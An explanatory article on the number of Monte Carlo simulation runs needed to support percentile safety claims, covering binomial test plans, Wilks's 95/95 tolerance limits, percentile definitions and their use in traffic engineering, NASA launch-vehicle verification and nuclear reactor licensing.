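# How many simulation runs a high-percentile safety claim needs, and how short tests let unsafe systems pass

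## What does a percentile claim from simulation runs say?

Engineers can rarely test a system in the real world as often as they would like, so they test it in a simulator. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer draws the uncertain inputs at random (wind, traffic, the habits of other drivers), plays the case through, and repeats this many times with fresh draws. Safety requirements for such systems are often percentile claims, meaning that the system must stay within a limit in a stated share of cases, commonly 95% or 99%. In *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, Hanson and Beard give the typical wording of such a requirement for NASA launch vehicles, which requires the analyst to show by Monte Carlo simulation that the vehicle meets a requirement in at least a given percentage of cases, with a 10% risk of a wrong pass. They explain that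 the risk figure is needed because without it, someone could make very few runs and declare success.

### The example

Suppose a city uses an automated controller to run its traffic signals, and the controller must clear a path for ambulances and fire engines. The city requires that the 95th percentile of emergency response delay, the seconds an emergency vehicle loses on its way, be at most 50 seconds in simulation. This example is invented, but traffic engineers use similar limits. For instance, *Traffic Operations Measures of Effectiveness (MOEs)* lists 55 seconds per vehicle as the maximum acceptable delay at an intersection with signals.

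A *run* is one execution of the simulation, which here covers one emergency call and one journey and produces one delay in seconds. Each run starts from a *scenario*, here the address of the emergency, the hour, the traffic and the weather. Each run also has a *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator and so fixes the chance events. An appendix to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Guidelines for Applying Traffic Microsimulation Modeling Software* (2019) lists some of these events, such as when a vehicle enters the network, whether its driver is timid or aggressive, and whether the driver takes the shortest path. Their effects add up. In the appendix's six runs of the same freeway interchange with different seeds, the average speeds differ by up to about 6 miles per hour by the end of the simulated period, a quarter of the mean speed at that point.

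A *test* is the whole set of runs used to reach one pass-or-fail verdict. (Hanson and Beard instead call a single execution a sample and the whole set a run.) The 50-second requirement is a *percentile limit*, and a run with a delay above 50 seconds is an *exceedance*.

### From a percentile to a count

The 95th percentile of a set of delays is the smallest value that has at least 95% of the delays at or below it. If that value is 50 seconds or less, then at most 5% of the delays exceed 50 seconds. Conversely, if at most 5% of the delays exceed 50 seconds, then at least 95% are at or below 50 seconds, so the 95th percentile cannot be larger than that. "The 95th percentile is at most 50 seconds" and "at most 5% of runs exceed 50 seconds" are therefore the same claim. Traffic engineers use this equivalence routinely. For example, *Queue Length*, a page of the Texas Department of Transportation's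 traffic manual, explains a 95th-percentile queue as the length that the queue has a 5% probability of exceeding.

This turns a question about a percentile into a question about counting. Call the true share of all possible runs that break the limit the *exceedance probability*, *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing exactly *k* exceedances in *n* runs is the binomial probability

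P(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

The formula doesn't depend on how the delays are distributed. It works the same way whether they follow a bell curve or form two clumps, which is why Hanson and Beard use it for the extreme loads and accelerations of a rocket. But it counts a delay of 51 seconds and a delay of ten minutes each as one exceedance, so a controller can meet the limit and still leave one ambulance in thirty stuck for ten minutes.

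Each run here yields a single delay, so the percentile is taken over runs. In traffic work, by contrast, a percentile often describes vehicles or time periods within a run.

### The runs made and the runs that could be made

A developer makes 20 runs and sorts the delays. The 95th percentile of those 20 is the 19th smallest, since 19 out of 20 is 95%. If that delay is 47 seconds, the figure is true of those 20 runs. But the city wants to know the 95th percentile of all the runs the simulator could produce, with every scenario and seed that might have come up, and that value is still unknown.

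The two can differ a good deal, and the test result is usually too low. The 19th of 20 delays falls below the true 95th percentile whenever no more than one run lands above the true value. For delays without ties, the binomial formula gives this a probability of 0.95^20 + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19 = 0.358 + 0.377, or about 74%. Hanson and Beard similarly warn engineers that applying a spreadsheet's percentile function to 2,000 simulated trajectories will usually underestimate the 99.865th percentile of the population.

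A larger test narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Hanson and Beard take the case of 2,000 widgets of which 5 fail, an observed failure rate of 0.25%. If that were the true rate, anything from about 2 to 8 failures in a second batch would be unsurprising. To set an upper limit that is wrong only one time in ten, they find the true rate at which only 10% of such tests would have 5 or fewer failures. That rate is 0.463%, nearly double the observed rate. A claim about the population therefore needs both a percentile and a confidence level. The percentile is the share of the population that must lie within the limit, and the confidence level measures how well the test guards against an unlucky sample of runs.

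A percentile claim also depends on what "all the runs that could be made" includes. Suppose that a fifth of the city's simulated calls come in the rush hour, that 20% of those exceed 50 seconds, and that only 1% of the others do. The overall exceedance probability is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8%, so the controller complies even though one rush-hour call in five exceeds the limit. Hanson and Beard address the same problem for rockets. If an analyst varies everything that is uncertain during design in one simulation, the resulting 99.865% figure does not hold for a particular vehicle that turns out heavy and slow. They therefore simulate the heavy vehicle and the light one separately. The city could likewise set the limit for the rush hour alone, but it has to write that into the requirement.

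### What 95% confidence means

Before testing, the developer or the city fixes a *test plan*, which sets the number of runs and the number of exceedances allowed. A system is *non-compliant* if its exceedance probability is higher than the requirement permits, here above 5%. The *consumer's risk* of a plan is the highest probability that it passes a non-compliant system, and the confidence level is one minus that risk. Under a plan with 95% confidence, any non-compliant system therefore passes at most 5% of the time. Although one exceedance in 20 runs is exactly 5%, the plan "20 runs, at most one exceedance" has a consumer's risk of about 74%, as calculated earlier, so a system just above the limit passes about three times in four.

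The *producer's risk* is the opposite error, the probability that a plan fails a good system. The names come from the trade in goods, where the buyer fears a bad batch and the maker fears losing a sound one. For the producer's risk to mean much, "good" has to include a margin. As Hanson and Beard point out, a plan with 10% consumer's risk fails a system sitting exactly at the limit 90% of the time. They recommend that the producer name a stricter failure rate of his own and then choose a plan that seldom fails a product which meets it. Otherwise the engineers over-design the system merely to get it through the test. (Statisticians draw both risks on one curve, the operating characteristic, which gives a plan's chance of passing for each true exceedance probability.)

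Confidence describes how often the procedure errs over many tests. People often mistake it for a 95% probability that the controller that has just passed complies, but that controller either complies or does not. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, trace the mistake to confusing what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows afterwards. Jerzy Neyman, who devised confidence intervals in the 1930s, wrote that "the answer is obviously in the negative" when he asked whether the stated probability applies to a particular case.

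A test plan's confidence level can differ widely from the probability that a controller that passes is compliant. Suppose a city tests 1,000 controllers with a plan that has 95% confidence. Of these, 900 are just above the limit, and 5% of them, or 45, pass. The other 100 are compliant and pass half the time, so 50 of them pass. Of the 95 controllers that pass, 45, or 47%, are non-compliant, even though the plan worked as designed. If nearly all the controllers were compliant, nearly all the passes would be correct. Calculating the probability that a particular controller is compliant therefore requires an estimate, from outside the test, of how common non-compliant controllers are. The guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* makes this point about confidence intervals in general, and calls the outside estimate a prior distribution. It adds that the 95% holds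 only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct.

People with statistical training make this mistake too. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found misunderstandings of statistical results in every group. The mistake also appears in official texts such as the FHWA appendix, which defines the confidence level as "the probability that the true mean lies within the target confidence interval". Even Hanson and Beard, who set out the calculation correctly, describe 10% consumer's risk as 90% confidence that a requirement is met once the analysis indicates so, a phrase most readers will misunderstand.

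### Run counts set for the mean

Many simulation guides do prescribe a number of runs, and a developer may be tempted to borrow it. The number usually serves a different purpose. TxDOT's *Number of Simulation Runs* recommends enough runs that an atypical one has minimal effect on the sample average, and gives a formula for the least number:

*N* = (*t* × *s* / (*e* × *x̄*))²

Here *x̄* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of a few preliminary runs, *e* is the tolerated error as a share of the mean, and *t* is the multiplier from Student's *t* distribution for 95% confidence. The formula comes from setting *t* times the standard error of the mean of *N* runs, *s*/√*N*, equal to the tolerated error, *e* × *x̄*, and solving for *N*.

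TxDOT takes the formula from FHWA, whose guidelines include a worked example. In four preliminary runs, the trip takes 32.7 minutes on average, the standard deviation is 1.46 minutes, and *t* is 3.182. With a tolerance of 5%, the formula gives (3.182 × 1.46 / (0.05 × 32.7))² = 8.07, which rounds up to nine runs. TxDOT generally requires at least 10 runs and caps the number at 25 per project.

This method is reasonable for a claim about averages, although *What Statistics Suggest about Required Runs for Simulating Signalized Intersection Delays*, a study of 55 Missouri intersections, found that average delays do not always follow the normal distribution that such formulas assume. The method does not suit a percentile limit. Its formula uses neither the 95th percentile nor the 50 seconds, and it aims to keep atypical runs from distorting the average, although the limit concerns exactly those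 runs.

One hypothetical controller gives a delay of 39 seconds in half its runs and 45 seconds in the other half. A second gives 41 seconds in nine runs out of ten and 51 seconds in one out of ten. Both have a mean of 42 and a standard deviation of 3, so with the same *t* and the same 5% tolerance the formula gives 21 runs for each. The first controller never breaks the limit, while the second breaks it in 10% of runs, twice what the city allows. Yet the second still has about a 36% chance of breaking the limit at most once in 21 runs (0.9^21 + 21 × 0.1 × 0.9^20 = 0.109 + 0.255).

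Even 25 runs, the Texas cap, are too few to support the claim. A controller whose exceedance rate is just over the 5% limit still has about a 28% chance (0.95^25) of completing 25 runs with no exceedances. For 95% confidence, that chance can be at most 5%, which requires at least 59 runs with no exceedances.

*Determining the Number of Simulations Needed for Stable Results* (Murphy, Harcum and colleagues, 2026) uses two dice to show that an estimate of a rare outcome's probability settles more slowly than an average, because small experiments contain so few rare outcomes. The average total is 7, and the chance of rolling a total of 2 or 3 is 8.3%. After 20 rolls, the average is typically within about half a point of 7, but about 18% of such experiments will not have produced a 2 or a 3 (computed as (11/12)^20).

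An example in FHWA's guidelines uses nine runs for each of two road schemes to compare their average "planning time index", which is the 95th-percentile travel time divided by the travel time on an empty road. Nine runs can show which average is higher when the difference is large, as it is in the example (1.85 against 2.65), but they cannot establish that 95% of runs stay under a limit.

### The simulator and the world

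All of these counts concern the simulated population. If the city's simulator understates every delay by six seconds, the controller has to meet a limit of 56 real seconds instead of 50. Even a million runs will not reveal this, because more runs reduce only sampling error. Hanson and Beard favour very large tests where computing power permits, but only if the model of the system and its uncertainties is right; otherwise, they write, "we are just playing with incorrect statistics".

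Checking the model requires real-world observations. Under FHWA's guidelines, the analyst compares simulated travel times with those from a real, representative day. At least 95% of the simulated values must fall within a band around the observed ones, and at least two thirds within a narrower band. The average error must also stay within set limits. In the guidelines' worked example, set in a fictional city, the simulation meets the first three criteria but fails the last, because its travel times are 1.0 minute too long on average and the limit is 0.61 minutes. The analyst has to adjust the model and check it again before using it to compare schemes.

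This works for roads that exist. For a road or controller that has not been built yet, there may be no data to compare the model with. TxDOT's *Alternatives Analysis* acknowledges this problem for models of future years, which cannot be validated for lack of data. The modeller keeps most of the settings from the model of the present road and relies on engineering judgement for the rest.

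## How many runs does the claim need at the least?

The figure of 59 runs for a 95th-percentile limit comes from a short calculation that works for any percentile and confidence level. The calculation is simplest for the strictest test plan, in which a single exceedance fails the system.

### The shortest plan

The share of all possible runs that comply with the limit is *q* = 1 − *p*, so one run complies with probability *q*. If the runs are independent, two runs both comply with probability *q* × *q*, and *n* runs all comply with probability *q*^*n*, which is the system's chance of passing.

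The city wants this chance to be small for every non-compliant controller. A controller that breaks the limit in 30% of runs is little danger, since it gets through even 20 runs with a probability of 0.7^20, less than one in a thousand. The hardest controller to catch has an exceedance probability only just above 5%, and it passes with a probability of almost exactly 0.95^*n*. This is the plan's consumer's risk. For a confidence level *C* it may be at most 1 − *C*, so with *q* set at the required share,

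*q*^*n* ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(*q*) ≤ ln(1 − *C*). Because *q* is less than 1, its logarithm is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*q*)

For the city, both *q* and *C* are 0.95, which engineers write as 95/95. The formula gives −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59 because the number of runs must be whole. With 58 runs the consumer's risk is 5.10%, and with 59 it is 4.85%. In *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, Pál and Makai (2002) print 58 in their table for reactor safety analysts, but add in a footnote that engineering practice accepts 59.

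The table gives the fewest runs for other requirements, all computed from the formula.

| Percentile limit | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 95th | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 99th | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9th | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the percentile requires far more additional runs than raising the confidence level. Going from 95% to 99% confidence increases the city's minimum from 59 runs to 90, while going from the 95th to the 99th percentile instead increases it from 59 to 299.

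A developer who can do only 40 runs cannot make the 95/95 claim by counting exceedances, however good the controller is. Forty runs without an exceedance support a claim about the 95th percentile with 87% confidence (1 − 0.95^40), or about the 92nd percentile with 95% confidence. The developer can make either claim, but has to choose which one before the test.

Pál and Makai also work out the probability that a particular system complies, which differs from the confidence level and needs an assumption from outside the test. They assume that every value of the compliant share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* runs without an exceedance, the probability that the compliant share is above 95% is then 1 − 0.95^(*n* + 1), so 58 runs are enough instead of 59. A city that knows most controllers on the market are slightly over the limit could not honestly treat all values as equally likely.

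### The rule of three

There is a shortcut for 95% confidence that needs no logarithms. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is −2.996, which is close to −3. The minimum number of runs is therefore about

*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

This is the rule of three. For exceedance probabilities of 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.1%, it gives 30, 60, 300 and 3,000 runs, where the exact answers are 29, 59, 299 and 2,995. Both approximations raise the number slightly, so the rule never gives too few runs.

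The rule also gives an upper bound for a set number of runs. After *n* runs without an exceedance, the exceedance probability is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. TxDOT requires at least 10 runs for its averages. If none of those 10 had an exceedance, the probability could still be as high as 30% (26% by the exact formula). With 25 runs, it could be as high as 12% (11%). For 100 runs the rule gives 3%, and Pál and Makai's exact table gives 2.96%.

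The numerator of 3 applies when the confidence is 95% and no run exceeds the limit. It falls to 2.3 for 90% confidence and rises to 4.6 for 99%. At 95% confidence, it rises to about 4.7 if one run exceeds the limit and to about 6.3 if two do.

### Allowing exceedances

A plan that allows no exceedances protects the city with the fewest runs, but it often rejects good controllers. A controller that breaks the limit in only 1% of runs, a fifth of what the city permits, has just a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without an exceedance (0.99^59). Many plans, including NASA's for launch vehicles, therefore allow a few exceedances and require more runs in return.

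The calculation adds up the binomial probabilities of every result that would count as a pass. If the plan allows *c* exceedances, then at 95/95 the number of runs has to satisfy

P(0) + P(1) + … + P(*c*) ≤ 0.05, with *p* = 0.05

There is no simple formula for *n*, so one tries larger values until the sum falls below 5%. If one exceedance is allowed, 92 runs give 0.95^92 + 92 × 0.05 × 0.95^91 = 0.0089 + 0.0432, or 5.2%, which is too high. With 93 runs the sum is 0.0085 + 0.0415, just under 5%. If two exceedances are allowed, 123 runs give 5.1% and 124 runs give 0.0017 + 0.0113 + 0.0365, or 4.95%. The controller with a 1% exceedance probability passes the 124-run plan 87% of the time.

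*Estimation of a quantile by Wilks' method*, a documentation page for the OpenTURNS software library, extends the list to nearly 1,000 runs. The table shows some of its entries, with the share of exceedances (computed) that each plan allows among its runs.

| Exceedances allowed | Fewest runs at 95/95 | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 124 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 208 | 2.4% |
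| 10 | 336 | 3.0% |
| 38 | 991 | 3.8% |

The observed share of runs over the limit must always be below 5%, to allow for the chance of a lucky sample. The margin shrinks as the test grows, but even with 991 runs the share must be under 5%. Run counts between the entries don't allow more exceedances than the lower entry does. For example, a developer who makes 80 runs still isn't allowed a single exceedance, because one exceedance requires at least 93 runs.

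The exact sum is safer than the bell-curve approximation in many textbooks, which gives too few runs here. Pál and Makai use the approximation for a table of how many runs must succeed at 95/95. The table accepts 108 successes out of 110, which allows two exceedances. By the exact sum, that plan passes a controller at the limit 8.3% of the time, not 5%. Allowing two exceedances while keeping that chance to at most 5% takes 124 runs, 14 more than the table requires.

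### The largest of 59 values

So far each run has counted only as a pass or a fail. But the runs also produce delays in seconds, and applying the same arithmetic to the largest delay gives a useful number.

Suppose the developer makes 59 runs and the longest delay is 47 seconds. The longest delay is below the true 95th percentile only if all 59 delays are. Each delay has a 0.95 probability of being below it, so the probability that all 59 are is 0.95^59, or 4.85%. In the other 95.15% of tests, the longest delay is at or above the 95th percentile. The developer can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the 95th percentile is at most 47 seconds. Statisticians call this 47-second bound a *tolerance limit*.

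As with the binomial formula, the shape of the distribution doesn't matter, because the 95th percentile is by definition the value that 95% of delays stay below. Sorted values are called *order statistics*, and the plans that allow exceedances correspond to order statistics below the largest. The second largest of 93 values is a 95/95 tolerance limit, and so is the third largest of 124.

The 95% figure assumes that no two delays are equal, but real delays may well tie, for instance when many ambulances have no delay. Chen and Zhou (1998), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, prove that the guarantee still holds, since ties can raise the confidence but not lower it. The largest of the 59 delays is strictly below the 95th percentile only if all 59 are. Even with ties, each delay has at most a 95% chance of being strictly below it, so the chance that all 59 are is at most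 0.95^59.

Pál and Makai checked the method on a skewed artificial distribution whose 95th percentile they knew to be 27.73. They drew 1,000 sets of 58 values, and the largest value in the set exceeded 27.73 in 949 of them, where the theory predicts about 950. French (2010), in *Response Surface Modeling of a Large Break Loss of Coolant Accident*, made a similar check with a fast approximate model of a reactor accident. The highest temperature fell short of the 95th percentile in 37 of 1,000 sets of 59 runs, against an expected 48. That gap is larger than average but within ordinary chance variation.

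The method is much worse at estimating the 95th percentile itself. In Pál and Makai's experiment, the largest values ranged from 22.62 to 132.27, the latter nearly five times the true percentile. On average, 98.3% of the population (59/60) lies below the largest of 59 values, so that value usually overshoots the 95th percentile. Jyrkama and Pandey, in *Uncertainty, Sample Size and the 95/95 Tolerance Limit*, therefore advise against using it as an estimate and recommend it for showing compliance with a set limit. If the longest of the city's 59 delays is 70 seconds, the controller fails the test, but its 95th percentile may still be 45 seconds.

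At 95/95, up to one run in twenty may still exceed the reported value, by any amount. For this reason, Pál and Makai advise stricter levels for safety cases, though they concede that the extra runs take considerable resources.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if the runs are independent. In *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2018) state the usual condition that the values must be independent and come from the same distribution. In the city's case, each run has to draw a new scenario and a new seed. If the developer repeats a single emergency call with 59 seeds, the test supports a claim about that call only, not about the city's calls in general.

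The values come from the same distribution only if the controller stays the same throughout the test. Suppose the developer makes 30 clean runs, adjusts the controller and makes another 29. Only the last 29 of these 59 runs test the controller that will go into service. If the adjustment has pushed it just over the limit, it still has a 0.95^29, or 23%, chance of passing all 29. The same applies to changes to the simulator.

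The developer also has to fix the plan before seeing any results. Suppose a developer plans 59 runs, sees one exceedance and continues to 93, since the 93-run plan allows one. Each plan alone has a consumer's risk of 5%. If the developer can use either, a controller at the limit passes with no exceedances in 59 runs (4.8%) or with one in the first 59 and none in the next 34 (0.151 × 0.95^34, or 2.6%), so the true risk is about 7.5%. Extending a test is legitimate if the plan provides for it from the start and the calculation includes every way to pass.

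### From Wilks to reactor licensing

Samuel Wilks, an American statistician, published the method in 1941 in an article on the sample sizes needed to set tolerance limits. According to Blatman and colleagues, the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced it to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s.

Reactor engineers had a use for it in analysing accidents they cannot stage in a working reactor. In one accident they must analyse, a burst pipe drains the cooling water from the core, and the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, heats up. They simulate this, but the simulation depends on many uncertain inputs. Analysts used to deal with the uncertainty by making every assumption pessimistic. But Pál and Makai point out that it is often impossible to tell beforehand which assumption is the pessimistic one, and that two approximations that are each cautious alone may not be cautious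 together.

The alternative is to use realistic assumptions and vary the inputs. Trying every combination is impractical. French's model has 14 uncertain inputs, and testing just a high and a low value of each would take 2^14, or 16,384, runs. If the analyst instead draws all the inputs at random for every run, 59 runs are enough for 14 inputs or for 400, because Wilks's formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

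US law requires a "high level of probability" that the core stays within certain limits during such an accident. The staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission interpret this as the 95th percentile in their *Final Safety Evaluation for WCAP-16009-P, Revision 0* (2004). They consider a higher figure unnecessary because the analysis already assumes that a piece of safety equipment fails during the accident. The evaluation approves ASTRUM, a method from the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse that applies Wilks's approach at 95/95. Westinghouse's previous method fitted a simple formula to the simulation results and then sampled from the formula. ASTRUM runs the full simulation every time, using a "frozen" version of the code so that nobody can alter it unnoticed between analyses.

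The NRC still uses this standard. Its *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* of April 2026 concerns fuel that stays in the reactor longer than it used to. Such fuel can crumble into fine fragments, which would escape if the cladding burst. The evaluation accepts an industry research institute's simulations as showing "with 95 percent probability at 95 percent confidence" that the cladding does not rupture in the accidents considered. The public version blacks out the details of the uncertainty analyses, so outsiders cannot check how many runs the claim is based on.

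### A waste repository and the 99th percentile

A regulation can determine how many runs are needed without stating the number. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico stores radioactive waste in a salt bed deep underground, and its operator has to simulate how much might escape. Each simulation draws one set of values, called a realisation, for the site's uncertain properties. It then produces a curve, called a complementary cumulative distribution function (CCDF), that shows the probability of exceeding each size of release.

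Section 194.34 of Title 40 of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires enough curves that "the maximum CCDF generated exceeds the 99th percentile of the population of CCDFs". It must do so with a probability of at least 0.95, at releases of 1 and 10 in the regulation's own units. At a release of 1, each realisation gives one number, the height of its curve. The highest of *n* numbers fails to exceed the 99th percentile with a probability of 0.99^*n*. Setting 0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05 gives *n* ≥ 298.07, so the operator needs at least 299 realisations. This calculation depends on random sampling from the entire range of the inputs, which the regulation also requires.

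The figure of 299 treats the two release sizes separately. If the highest curve had to exceed the 99th percentile at both sizes in the same test, with a joint probability of 0.95, 299 realisations might not be enough, because the two chances of missing could add up to nearly 10%. In the worst case, keeping their sum below 5% would take 368 realisations (from 2 × 0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05). The wording allows either reading, though the separate one seems more natural.

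This rule makes sure that the sample reaches far enough into the tail, but unlike the city's test, it does not require the highest curve to stay under a limit. The section, headed *Results of performance assessments*, requires the operator to display the full range of curves and to show with 95% confidence that their mean meets the limits on releases. A repository could therefore comply even if some of its 299 curves were over the limits. Section 194.55 of the Code of Federal Regulations uses the same 99th-percentile wording for radiation doses and for contamination of drinking water sources.

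### Several limits at once

Most systems have to meet more than one limit. In the reactor accident, the regulator looks at the cladding's peak temperature, its oxidation at the worst spot and its oxidation across the whole core. The city might add limits on how long pedestrians wait and how late the buses run. Nuclear engineers disputed for several years whether 59 runs are still enough.

Guba, Makai and Pál argued in a 2003 article that the number of runs has to grow with the number of outputs. They wanted to use the runs to calculate a tolerance limit for each output, so that 95% of all possible runs would lie below all the limits at once. Having 95% confidence in such limits (the 95/95 criterion) takes 59 runs for one output, 93 for two and 124 for three.

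These numbers match those for plans with zero, one and two exceedances because each added output can add another run that sets the limit. With a single output, the run with the largest value sets the tolerance limit. With three outputs, the longest ambulance delay may come from one run, the longest pedestrian wait from another and the latest bus from a third. Three runs then set the joint limit, and the calculation is the same as for the third-largest value of a single output. If a developer made only 59 runs and reported the largest value of each of the three outputs as a joint limit, the guaranteed confidence would drop from 95% to 57% (computed from the binomial sum). With two outputs, it would be 80%.

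Nutt and Wallis (2004), in *Evaluation of nuclear safety from the outputs of computer codes*, considered a different case, in which regulations already set a limit for each output. Orechwa (2005) responded in *Comments on 'Evaluation of nuclear safety from the outputs of computer codes'*. Wallis (2006) returned to the question in *Evaluating the probability that the outputs of a computer code* and found that the number of criteria does not affect the confidence that enough runs will meet all of them.

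To see why, suppose each run scores yes if it stayed within every limit and no otherwise. Let *q* be the share of all possible runs that would score yes. Then *n* runs all score yes with probability *q*^*n*, as before, so 59 runs that all score yes are enough at 95/95, whether there is one limit or thirty.

Both sides calculated correctly, but for different claims. The city sets its limits before the test, at 50 seconds for ambulances and at other fixed values for pedestrians and buses. Each run's score then depends on that run alone, and 59 runs are enough. The developer needs 124 runs if it instead makes the runs first and then claims that 95% of all runs stay below 47 seconds for ambulances, 80 for pedestrians and 30 for buses. It needs more because those limits come from the sample itself, and an unlucky sample can make any of the three too low.

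Requiring each limit to hold in 95% of runs is weaker than requiring all limits to hold together in 95% of runs. Suppose a controller breaks each of three limits in 4.9% of runs, and never breaks two in the same run. It meets the first requirement, but it breaks some limit in 14.7% of runs, nearly three times the 5% that the second allows.

Pál and Makai warn that testing the outputs separately can lead to wrong safety decisions. This can happen when the plan allows exceedances. Suppose the city wants all three limits to hold together in 95% of runs, but the developer tests each limit separately, allowing at most one exceedance in 93 runs. A controller that breaks some limit in 5% of runs, with the failures split evenly among the three limits and never two in the same run, passes all three tests about 15% of the time. The plan is meant to keep that chance to at most 5%, but the three tests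 together allow up to three bad runs. Counting any run that breaks any limit as one exceedance brings the chance back to at most 5%. Plans that allow no exceedances avoid the problem, because passing all three tests then means that no run broke any limit.

Westinghouse chose 124 runs for ASTRUM. French says the number is 124 because the analysis has to satisfy three criteria, and notes that AREVA, another reactor manufacturer, required 59 runs in its method. The NRC accepted the 124 runs as showing that the criteria are met at 95/95.

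Westinghouse would need fewer than 124 runs if it only had to show that the reactor stays within its fixed limits. With no exceedances, 124 runs would give 99.8% confidence (1 − 0.95^124) instead of 95%. But power companies also submit the calculated values. According to French, the regulator often asks for the run with the highest temperature and its inputs, and the NRC's approval of ASTRUM requires each plant's application to report its oxidation and hydrogen results. Westinghouse needs 124 runs for the three reported values to serve together as 95/95 tolerance limits. A city that only wants to know whether a system meets limits it has already set could allow two of the 124 runs to break a limit.

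## How often does a short test give the wrong verdict?

A plan that requires 59 runs with no exceedances keeps the chance of a wrong pass below 5% for every non-compliant controller. But a developer may have time for only 10 or 20 runs, and the controller's true exceedance probability *p* may be far above or below the limit. A plan's operating characteristic covers all these cases by giving the chance that a controller passes at each value of *p*.

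### Building the curve

A controller that breaks the 50-second limit in 10% of runs, twice the rate the city permits, has a 35% chance of completing 10 runs without breaking it (0.9^10). The chance falls to 12% for 20 runs (0.9^20) and 0.2% for 59 runs (0.9^59).

The table repeats the calculation for several plans and controllers. Each entry is the probability that the controller passes, computed from the binomial sum.

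| Test plan | *p* = 1% | *p* = 2% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 runs, no exceedances | 90% | 82% | 60% | 35% |
| 20 runs, no exceedances | 82% | 67% | 36% | 12% |
| 20 runs, at most one | 98% | 94% | 74% | 39% |
| 59 runs, no exceedances | 55% | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 124 runs, at most two | 87% | 55% | 5% | 0.02% |
| 311 runs, at most nine | 99.9% | 90% | 5% | under 0.01% |

An ideal test would pass every controller in the first three columns and none in the last. The 10-run plan passes the bad controller about a third of the time, and its consumer's risk, shown in the 5% column, is 60%. Requiring 20 clean runs reliably catches only gross failures. A controller has to break the limit in about 14% of runs (1 − 0.05^(1/20)), nearly three times the permitted share, before its chance of passing falls to 5%.

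### Comparing the sample percentile with the limit

A developer might compute the 95th percentile of the 20 delays, instead of counting exceedances, and check that it is at most 50 seconds. If the percentile is the 19th smallest delay, the largest delay doesn't affect the result. The check is then the same as the plan "20 runs, at most one exceedance", and the controller with 10% exceedances passes it 39% of the time (0.9^20 + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9^19 = 0.122 + 0.270), about three times as often as it passes the plan that allows none.

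The result can also depend on how the software defines a sample percentile. In 1996 the statisticians Hyndman and Fan compared nine commonly used definitions. Three of them round to an observed value and six interpolate between neighbouring values, according to *Sample quantiles* (2017), by the statistical software company SAS.

Suppose the two largest of the 20 delays are 48 and 90 seconds. A percentile definition that uses rounding takes the 19th-smallest delay, 48 seconds, so the controller passes.

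The interpolating definitions place each sorted delay on a scale from 0 to 1 and take the value at 0.95. Definition 7 in Eurostat's *Detailed algorithms* places the *k*th of *N* values at (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1), so the 19th delay is at 18/19, or 0.947, and the largest is at 1. The point 0.95 is one twentieth of the way from the 19th delay to the largest, so the percentile is 48 + 0.05 × 42 = 50.1 seconds, and the controller narrowly fails.

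Definition 6 instead uses *k*/(*N* + 1), which puts the 19th delay at 19/21, or 0.905, and the largest at 20/21, or 0.952. The 0.95 point then lies 95% of the way from the 19th delay to the largest, so the percentile is 48 + 0.95 × 42 = 87.9 seconds.

All three are standard. Definition 7 is the default in the statistics language R, in Julia, and in the Python packages SciPy and NumPy, while SAS has a different default (SAS, 2021). Of the nine definitions, three give 48 seconds for these 20 delays and the other six give between 50.1 and 87.9 seconds (computed). Someone who repeats the developer's calculation in a different program may therefore reach the opposite verdict from the same runs.

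Choosing a stricter definition of the percentile helps only a little. With 20 runs, all nine definitions give a value between the second-longest delay and the longest, inclusive. The chance of passing therefore lies between that of the plan that allows no exceedances and that of the plan that allows one, or between 36% and 74% for a controller just over the limit. If the second-longest delay is 48 seconds, a controller can pass under definition 7 with a longest delay of up to 88 seconds, but under definition 6 with only up to 50.1 seconds.

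In large tests, the percentile definitions differ by less than two places in the sorted list, and neighbouring values are usually closer together than in small tests. But none of the definitions includes a margin for an unlucky sample. For 2,000 simulated rocket trajectories, definition 7 puts the 99.865th percentile between the fourth and third largest values. Hanson and Beard also interpolate, but they choose the position that gives a consumer's risk of 10%, which is three quarters of the way from the second largest value to the largest.

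### NASA's test plans

Hanson and Beard give a table of the number of runs that test plans require for two failure rates, 0.27% and 0.135%. In a normal distribution, 0.27% of values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, and half of those, 0.135%, lie on each side.

| Failures allowed | 0.27% limit, 10% risk | 0.135% limit, 10% risk | 0.135% limit, 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 852 | 1,705 | 514 |
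| 1 | 1,440 | 2,880 | 1,243 |
| 2 | 1,970 | 3,941 | 1,981 |

A test that allows two failures in 1,970 runs is almost the same as one that allows two in 1,981. The consumer's risk is 10% against a limit of 0.27%, but 50% against a limit half as large. A result of two failures in about 2,000 runs is therefore hard to judge without knowing which limit it is meant to support.

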